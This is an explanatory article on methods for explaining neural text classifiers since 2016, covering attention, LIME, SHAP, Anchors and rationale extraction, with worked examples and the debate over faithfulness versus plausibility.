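# Explaining the predictions of neural text models: methods, tests and expectations since 2016

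## Neural text models as black boxes, and what was hoped in 2016

Explanation methods for neural text models are techniques for giving the reasons behind a model's outputs, such as why it rated a review at two stars or sent an email to the spam folder. Researchers proposed several of the best-known methods around 2016, when neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training) were overtaking older methods at many language tasks. These networks were called black boxes because people could see the text that went in and the label that came out, but could not explain how one led to the other. Some of the methods fit a simple model around one prediction, some train a network to select the words it will use, and others take scores from the network's own gradients or attention. People have argued ever since about how much any of these methods reveals about what the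 network did.

### How a text classifier of 2016 worked

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a good example of a neural text model. The model takes the text of a review from the website Yelp and outputs a probability for each rating from one to five stars.

The model first replaces each word with a list of 200 numbers, called the word's vector. The initial values come from word2vec, a program that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers.

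Next comes a recurrent network, which goes through a sentence one word at a time and carries along a state, here 50 numbers, that it updates at each step:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The gate $z_t$ consists of 50 numbers between 0 and 1 that set, entry by entry, how much of the old state the candidate replaces. The network computes both the candidate and the gate from the current word's vector and the old state. A second recurrent network does the same from right to left. Joining the two states gives 100 numbers for each word that depend on the whole sentence.

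To get from a row of word states to one vector for the sentence, the model uses attention. It scores each state, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t^\top u_w)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k^\top u_w)}, \qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The vector $u_t$ is a transformed copy of $h_t$, and $u_w$ is a vector learned in training, which Yang and colleagues liken to a fixed query about which word is informative. If three words scored 2, 0 and 0, their attention weights $\alpha_t$ would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model then repeats the procedure with sentences in place of words and ends with 100 numbers for the whole review. A last layer turns these into five scores, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights slightly, over hundreds of thousands of rated reviews, to make the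 correct rating more probable.

The older approach, by contrast, is a linear model on word counts. It has one weight per word for each rating, so anyone can look up how much "delicious" counts toward five stars. On the 2015 set of Yelp reviews, the linear model predicted 58.0% of the ratings correctly, the best of the older methods 62.4%, and the neural network 71.0%.

The network has no such number to look up. Its word-level recurrent pair alone contains 75,300 weights (from the equations, $3 \times (200 \times 50 + 50 \times 50 + 50)$ in each direction), and all of them take part in processing every word. The effect of each weight on the output depends on the gates, which depend on the other words. Yang and colleagues print a review by a customer who doesn't even like scallops but found these ones amazing. At some point in the computation, the words about not liking scallops stop counting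 against the restaurant, but no weight represents that step. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) had already noted that it was unclear how such models build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. *Making computers explain themselves*, an MIT News article of October 2016, stated more bluntly that a trained network may classify very well, "but even its creators will have no idea why".

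Yang and colleagues claimed that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision", and they printed reviews in which words like "delicious" and "amazing" carried the highest weights. They also found that "good" tended to get low weights in one-star reviews and higher ones as the rating rose. These patterns are suggestive, but the attention weight multiplies $h_t$, which summarises the sentence around a word, so a high weight at the position of "delicious" is not quite a weight on the word alone.

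People had complained about opaque neural networks long before 2016. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) already covered a family of methods for turning trained networks into readable rules. In the same decade, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described querying networks as black boxes to grow decision trees whose predictions matched the networks' on 86 to 96% of test cases. However, these networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and none of the four tasks involved ordinary prose.

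### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one prediction. A built-in explanation comes from the model's design, so the model cannot predict without producing it.

Rationale extraction is strictly a built-in method, although surveys commonly group it with post-hoc ones. In the version that Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola of MIT presented in 2016, one module selects a short part of the text, the rationale, and a second module predicts from that selection alone. The two modules train together, so the explanation is not added after training. A built-in explanation is not necessarily a good one, however. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any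 other.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example that a review got two stars because of "cold" and "waited". A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that it lowers the rating of any review that mentions a refund. Most of the methods of 2016 are local, and most of them produce an attribution, which is a list of scores meant to measure how much each input word or feature contributed to the prediction. Software usually displays an attribution as a heat map, with high-scoring words in darker colours. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a heat map amounts to a claim, possibly false, about which parts of the input mattered more to the model.

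The two most important terms in this field are faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. As *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility, an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful.

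An invented case shows how an explanation can seem sensible without being faithful to the model. A hospital trains a model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Most of the urgent letters in the training data came from one clinic, whose stationery has "Ward 6" in the footer, and the model learns to rely on the footer. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. The hospital also trains a second program on explanations written by doctors, and this program highlights "chest pain" and "short of breath" in every urgent letter. The doctor on duty finds the highlights sensible because she would have given the same reasons. Then a letter arrives from a different clinic, with the same symptoms but no footer, and the model classifies it as routine. A faithful explanation would have highlighted "Ward 6", which would have looked ridiculous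 but allowed the hospital to find the problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same mechanism in general terms, saying that a generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she believes is the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

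Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. People who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't help either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. This argument seems hard to answer, but it leaves open what to measure instead.

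Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Researchers have been slow to agree on how to do that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still lists measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

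### What people hoped for

In 2016 few people drew these distinctions, and people wanted different things from explanations. The MIT researchers had doctors in mind. Lei told MIT News that one major reason why doctors don't trust machine learning "is that there's no evidence". Barzilay extended the point to any field in which a wrong prediction is costly. Jaakkola had the more unusual hope that laypeople could also influence the model, since someone who knows nothing about training algorithms may still be able to say what the rationale for a particular prediction is. He also spoke of verifying that a model makes its prediction "in the right way". This check requires a faithful explanation, whereas a doctor can judge a piece of evidence on its merits regardless of where it came from.

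In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals to make AI explainable to users such as intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous machines. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), dated 10 August, sought a set of machine learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An analyst whose software recommends looking into some activity, for instance, needs to know why. The word "appropriately" matters because a good explanation would sometimes lower a user's trust.

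DARPA saw the problem as a by-product of AI's success. Early AI systems drew logical inferences and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive and brittle, and the learned models that replaced them worked better but explained less. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, and it planned to fund work across the whole range. Teams could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, develop models with a readable structure, or experiment on any model as a black box and infer an approximate model from its behaviour. DARPA cited LIME as an existing example of the last approach. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits the programme with turning explainable AI into a formal research enterprise, which seems fair, but it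 also lists LIME among the techniques the programme funded, which does not fit the call. In the passage that cited LIME, DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with appropriate trust unless something else guarantees that the stories are true.

The programme started in May 2017. That November, its manager presented the goal as a list of questions from a user, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?", in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017). In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha hold that explanations must be assessed by how they help human users. The system with the highlighted commas would score well on some of DARPA's proposed measures, such as task performance, but worse on whether users could predict what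 the system would do next.

The third hope was legal. In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. Their argument combines Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and requires safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, with Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 does not itself mention explanation, and according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the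 Black Box* (2017), the GDPR contains no legally binding right to one.

Goodman and Flaxman also suggested that an adequate explanation would, at a minimum, relate input features to predictions. One could then ask which features play the largest role, or whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan to an applicant from a minority. The first question is a request for an attribution. Goodman and Flaxman were much less sure that anyone could answer it for a neural network, and asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a multilayer net.

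### Lipton's dissent

The sharpest criticism came at a workshop in New York in June 2016, before DARPA's call and the MIT interview. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called the task of interpretation "underspecified". Researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and they gave inconsistent reasons for wanting interpretability. One such reason was trust, but if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a demonstrably accurate model already deserves it and an explanation adds nothing.

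Lipton did think the demand for interpretability had a real basis. People ask for interpretations when accuracy on test data doesn't measure what they care about. His best example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

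He then distinguished two meanings of "interpretable". Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure comes with guarantees. Post-hoc explanation concerns what other information a user can get from the model, which may be useful even if it doesn't show the mechanism. People offer only post-hoc explanations of their decisions, and the process that produces those explanations may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

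Given this distinction, the contrast between readable linear models and unreadable networks is too simple. A linear model with thousands of features is too big to hold in mind, and its weights can be fragile. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for instance, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes information about old age or infancy. Lipton also declined to treat transparency as an end in itself. He warned that winning over doctors with simple models might get in the way of improving health care.

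He anticipated the later worry about plausibility when he warned that tuning post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce an algorithm that gives misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He also asked, about the European right to explanation, how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He concluded that researchers who propose a post-hoc method should fix a clear objective and give evidence that their explanations achieve it.

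## Fitting a simple model around one prediction: LIME and Shapley values

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for models too complex to describe as a whole. Such a model may still behave simply when its input changes only a little, much as a curve looks straight close up. LIME therefore runs the model on many altered copies of one text and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complex one, and it only has to be accurate near that text. Its weights serve as the explanation.

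Lipton wanted anyone who proposes a post-hoc method to fix a clear objective, and LIME at least has one that fits in a formula. It also has several settings that somebody must choose, and the phrase "not good" is enough to show how much they matter. Suppose an invented classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| no words | 0.5 |
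| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

The classifier has learned that "not" reverses "good". An attribution nonetheless has to give "good" a single score.

### LIME step by step

LIME first describes the text in terms a reader can follow, as a list of its distinct words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. The explanation uses only these words, though the model may represent each one as 200 numbers. The list does not record word positions, so marking a word as absent removes it everywhere it occurs.

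LIME then makes altered copies of the text, deleting a random number of randomly chosen words from each. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class being explained. If the classes are ratings from one to five stars, each rating needs its own explanation. The method is called "model-agnostic" because it doesn't require looking inside the model.

Next, each copy $z$ gets a weight that depends on its distance $D$ from the original text $x$:

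$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This function, the proximity kernel, gives the original text a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as more words are removed. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.

Finally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ with the smallest weighted squared loss:

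$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for a copy $z$, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's output for $z'$, the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. An error on a copy close to the original counts more than the same error on a distant one.

The phrase "not good" has only four versions, so there is no need to sample. Give the whole phrase a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best fit is then

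$$g = 0.97 - 0.66\,[\text{not}] - 0.16\,[\text{good}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME would show both words as evidence against a positive review, with "not" about four times as strong. For the whole phrase the surrogate gives 0.15, which is close to the classifier's 0.1. For the empty text it gives 0.97 where the classifier gives 0.5, but that mistake costs little because the empty text has so little weight.

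A real review can have hundreds of words, and a surrogate with hundreds of weights would be no easier to read than the network. LIME therefore allows at most $K$ words in an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten in their simulations. Trying every set of ten words would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and thereby sets many weights to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ words have non-zero weights, then refits those weights by least squares without the penalty.

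With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and around ten minutes for a large image network.

### Choosing which predictions to show

A user learns little about the whole model from one explanation and won't read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a few predictions that together cover the important words.

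It starts from a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of text $i$, or zero if the word isn't in that explanation. The importance of a word over the whole collection is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a word that helps to explain many texts scores highly. The value of a set $V$ of texts is the total importance of the words that occur in at least one of their explanations:

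$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\bigr]\; I_j$$

Each word counts toward coverage only once. Suppose "refund" has importance 3, "cold" has 2 and "waited" has 1. A review explained by "refund" and "cold" adds 5 and is chosen first. After that, a review explained by "refund" alone adds nothing, while one explained by "waited" adds 1 and is the better choice. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but choosing the text that adds the most coverage at each step reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage. Because coverage is calculated from LIME's own weights, this guarantee is useful only to the extent that those weights are accurate.

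### What LIME promised, and the newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues claim that LIME can explain any classifier "in a faithful way", by which they mean local fidelity: the explanation must match the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the text, but not necessarily elsewhere. On models simple enough to inspect directly, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the models used. However, an explanation can match a model's behaviour without describing its computation. Two networks that give the same outputs on all the altered copies of the text will get the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently.

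Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a list of present and absent parts can be too crude to express what a model relies on. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". By the same reasoning, a list of words can't express reliance on word order. They also note that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing this figure to the user, but the figure may not be a reliable guide. In the toy example, the surrogate for "not good" accounts for 85% of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs, even though no linear model can express that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

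LIME's best-known success with text came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. But when LIME explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that the test accuracy could not reveal, because the held-out posts came from the same collection. Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, since the classifier then picked up the names of people who posted often.

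To check how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, against 50% for guessing. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which reached 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first on the newsgroup test (88.6%). Anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages, but most people without machine learning expertise picked the better one after seeing explanations.

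This is good evidence that LIME can expose a shortcut nobody was looking for. A word count would also have found "Posting", but only if someone had thought to count it. The case is a favourable one for LIME, though, because a linear surrogate can represent the effect of a single word that pushes the prediction in one direction whatever the other words are.

The text models in the 2016 paper were decision trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and random forests, none of them deep networks. The closest to neural text processing was a random forest that used averaged word2vec vectors. The paper's neural example was Inception, Google's image classifier. LIME hid patches of the picture instead of words, and showed that the fretboard had led the network to mistake an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The paper had no example of a recurrent network like the one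 Yang and colleagues built, so for those networks its claim to explain "any classifier" rested on the procedure being general.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's objective doesn't determine the right kernel or kernel width. Late in 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* pointed out that LIME's scores can be seen as approximations of Shapley values, with a different weighting kernel. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this observation into a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

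Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. A member's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when that member joins, averaged over all the possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. For a text classifier, the words are the team and the predicted probability is the payoff.

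For the phrase "not good", the probability starts at 0.5 with the empty text. If "good" is added first, the probability rises to 0.9, a change of +0.4. If "good" is added after "not", the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of -0.3. The score for "good" is the average of these changes, +0.05. For "not", the changes are -0.1 when it is added first and -0.8 when it is added second, so its score is -0.45. The two scores add up to -0.40, which equals the change in probability from the empty text to the full phrase.

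With more words, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all the words and $S$ runs over the sets that leave out word $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that always sum to the prediction, give zero to absent features, and never fall when a feature's contribution grows. LIME's scores in the example don't meet the first condition, because its surrogate gives 0.15 for the phrase and the classifier gives 0.1.

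An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which means over a million runs for a text of 20 words. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed an approximation called Kernel SHAP. It keeps LIME's regression but drops the limit on the number of words and replaces the kernel with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of words in the text and $|z'|$ is the number that a copy keeps. In a text of ten words, a copy that keeps nine has weight 0.1, a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014, and a copy that keeps only one has 0.1 again. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. Applied to "not good", this regression gives +0.05 and -0.45, as before. In tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the earlier way of estimating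 Shapley values by sampling.

Kernel SHAP and LIME both fit a regression, but they weight the altered copies of the input very differently. LIME gives the least weight to copies with almost all words removed, while Kernel SHAP gives them as much weight as copies with almost none removed. A Shapley value is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves near the input.

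SHAP also has to define what the model outputs when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the average prediction over inputs that share the features in $S$. For text, this would require many realistic reviews that contain "good" but otherwise vary. In practice, people approximate the average by assuming that features are independent or by replacing missing words with a fixed substitute. This choice can change the result. Suppose most reviews are favourable and the average prediction is 0.7. If 0.7 replaces 0.5 as the value for the empty text and the other three probabilities stay the same, the Shapley value of "good" changes from +0.05 to -0.05.

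### Why "good" changes sign

The simplest way to score "good" is to delete it from the phrase and measure the change in probability. The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the word contributes -0.3. The same word in the same phrase now has three scores, one of which differs in sign from the other two.

All three can be written as weighted averages of the effect of adding "good" when "not" is absent (+0.4) and the effect of adding it when "not" is present (-0.3). They differ in how much weight they give each effect.

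| Method | Share for "not" absent | Share for "not" present | Score of "good" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0% | 100% | -0.30 | -0.80 |
| Local linear fit | 20% | 80% | -0.16 | -0.66 |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% | +0.05 | -0.45 |

These scores are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Deletion measures what a word does in this exact text, given all the other words. The Shapley value divides the total change from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two words. The local fit gives the slope of the best linear approximation near the phrase, where the kernel defines "near". Confusing these measures can mislead a user. Someone who sees +0.05 next to "good" may conclude that removing the word would make the classifier's output less positive, when it would make it much more positive.

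Lundberg and Lee's experiment contains a similar case. They made up a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, removing the fever raises the score by 3, so deletion gives the fever a value of -3, but its Shapley value is +1. The participants knew how the score worked, and their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. But Lundberg and Lee had asked them to assign credit for the output, which is what Shapley values are designed to do.

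### Rules, and models that produce text

In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also introduced LIME, explain a prediction with a rule instead of dividing credit between words. An anchor is a rule such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'good', the prediction is negative", and it qualifies if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of altered texts that satisfy the rule. The search adds one word at a time, keeps the ten best candidates at each step, and prefers rules that apply to more texts. They applied both methods to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence with "not bad", which could mislead anyone who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good". The anchors were "not bad" for positive and "not good" for negative. In the toy example, the rule needs both "not" and "good", because Anchors replaces the missing words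 with similar ones and "not" followed by "bad" comes out positive. If it deleted the missing words instead, the four probabilities show that "not" alone would be enough for a negative prediction. However, a prediction close to the model's decision boundary may need a rule so long that it applies to hardly any other text.

A translation system outputs a sentence, so it has no single probability to explain. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, adapted LIME's approach to this case. A separate network, trained to compress and reconstruct sentences, produces variations on the input, such as "Students said they looked around to his class" for "Students said they looked forward to his class", and the system translates each one. A logistic regression then estimates how much the appearance of each word in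 the original translation depends on each input word, and a last step groups the most strongly connected input and output words. To test the method, they trained an English-to-French translator after adding "However" to the start of about 6,000 English sentences whose French versions used the informal "tu". The method found a strong link between "However" and "tu", and deleting "However" from the input made the translation formal. On Microsoft's commercial translator, it linked "charming" to the feminine "danseuse" where the English didn't specify a gender. But some variations aren't sensible English. With more randomness, the network produced "What having they: visit to his language?", and a system's response to such input may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences.

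### How much LIME's explanations vary

Removing different words from a 100-word text can produce about $10^{30}$ versions, and LIME samples a few thousand of them. A second run samples different versions and may give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples by their proximity to the original text.

Later tests don't support that reason. *GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME was more stable without the weighting, especially when the kernel was narrow. This is probably because random deletion produces few copies close to the original. If LIME is equally likely to keep any number of words from 1 to 100 in a 100-word text, only about one copy in ten keeps more than 90. With a narrow kernel, the other nine get little weight, so the fit depends on a small part of the sample.

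Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. The classifier, a simple method based on word frequencies called naive Bayes, had to separate posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another, it selected mostly uninformative words. On the atheism and Christianity posts, where Zhang and colleagues recorded six words per run, the words could differ between runs. They considered all three words for the first post relevant, which seems doubtful because "sternlight" and "netcom" look like the name of a frequent poster and his internet provider. The explanation may well be right about the classifier, in which case the classifier is using another shortcut.

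Results on tables of numbers are similar. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run selected five features, but only three features were selected consistently.

Kernel width causes a different kind of variation, which more samples can't remove. If the squared distance in "not good" is the number of deleted words, a kernel width of 1 gives "good" a score of -0.11, and a width of 3 gives it +0.03. The score approaches the deletion score of -0.3 as the width shrinks, and +0.05 as the width grows. For two words, that upper limit is also the Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable effect when they changed how far from the input LIME draws its samples. They generated artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. With the default setting, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the regions. When they reduced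 the sampling distance to a tenth for one data point, LIME found the three features that mattered in that region. They knew where to look because they had built the data. *Green LIME* (2025) calls it "difficult, if not impossible" to set a reasonable kernel width when nobody knows the shape of the model's decision surface, as is usual with a black box.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeat the same explanation, but only by repeating the same arbitrary sample. Most of the more serious remedies change the sampling. S-LIME keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the selected features are stable. *GLIME* draws copies from a distribution concentrated near the input, and needs fewer of them for the same stability. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) picks each new sample for the information it is expected to add. It also describes BayLIME, an earlier variant that uses prior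 knowledge to stabilize the weights. *Green LIME* uses methods from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which trials to run. Another variant is stable because it uses groups of similar training examples instead of random samples, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that it may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce. OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that best balances stability and fit.

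It is hard to tell which of these is best. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed nearly fifty variants and found code for only about half. Many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, and there was no agreed standard for evaluating them. Only two variants were made specifically for text. One uses a model's attention weights to decide which words to vary, and the other replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

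## Training a network to select its own evidence: rationale extraction

LIME and SHAP explain models that are already trained, while rationale extraction trains a model that has to select its evidence before it predicts. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), a network called the generator selects this evidence, the rationale, and a second network, the encoder, predicts from it. In the paper's example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

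The training data contains only reviews and ratings, with no labels for the words the generator should mark, so the two networks have to find useful words by trial and error.

### The generator and the encoder

The generator gives each word $x_t$ a mark $z_t$, which is 1 if the encoder will receive the word and 0 if it won't. It runs a recurrent network over the text in both directions, turns each word's state into a probability, and draws the marks at random from these probabilities. A simpler version draws the marks independently of each other. In the version Lei and colleagues call dependent, each word's probability also depends on the marks already drawn, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

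The encoder is a recurrent network with its own weights. It goes through the selected words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1, where 1 means five stars. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the reviewer's rating $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(z,x,y) = \bigl(\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\bigr)^2$$

With this loss alone, the generator could simply mark every word. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

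$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the breaks, the places where a selection starts or stops. For the beer reviews, $\lambda_1$ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ was twice as large. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.0003 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.0006, six consecutive words in the middle of a review have two breaks and add $6 \times 0.0003 + 2 \times 0.0006 = 0.0030$ to the loss. Six isolated words have twelve breaks and add $6 \times 0.0003 + 12 \times 0.0006 = 0.0090$. This is almost as much as getting the rating wrong by half a star, which is an error of 0.1 on the encoder's scale and adds 0.01.

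The penalty is there to help the reader. An encoder might predict just as well from six scattered adjectives as from a phrase, but people find the phrase easier to read. Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable.

### Why the generator needs a sampled gradient

Training normally relies on calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This works for the encoder but not for the generator's marks. A slight change to the generator's weights usually leaves every mark the same, so the loss doesn't change, and when a mark does flip, the loss jumps. Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* that the gradient of such a choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points. Wu describes three ways to handle this: using a stand-in for the missing gradient, replacing the hard choice with a smooth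 one, or sampling.

Lei and colleagues sample. They minimise the expected cost, which is the loss plus the penalty, averaged over all possible selections according to their probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the generator's weights. However, the average beer review has 145 words and so about $4 \times 10^{43}$ possible selections. The following identity makes it possible to estimate the gradient from a few of them:

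$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(z)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It uses only the loss for each sampled selection and the probability that the generator assigned to that selection.

Suppose a text has only one word, which the generator selects with probability $p = 0.5$, and the cost is 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it. The expected cost is $0.05 - 0.04p$, so its gradient is -0.04 and training should raise $p$. A sample that includes the word gives a gradient estimate of $0.01 \times 1/0.5 = +0.02$, which would lower $p$. A sample without the word gives $0.05 \times (-1/0.5) = -0.10$. The two estimates average to the true gradient, but neither is close to it. In a real review, 145 marks vary at once and share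 one cost, so it is hard to tell which marks were responsible. Lei and colleagues report that their models selected poorly early in training and improved after some exploration.

### Beer reviews and Ubuntu questions

The main test used 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression. People who liked one thing about a beer tended to like the rest (the ratings had an average correlation of 63.5%), so a model could predict the appearance rating fairly well from a sentence about the smell.

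Lei and colleagues removed much of the correlation between the aspect ratings before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four, and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with the largest prediction errors. They dropped taste because its rating was still too closely correlated with the overall rating.

For 994 other reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence described. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect:

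| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent marks | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
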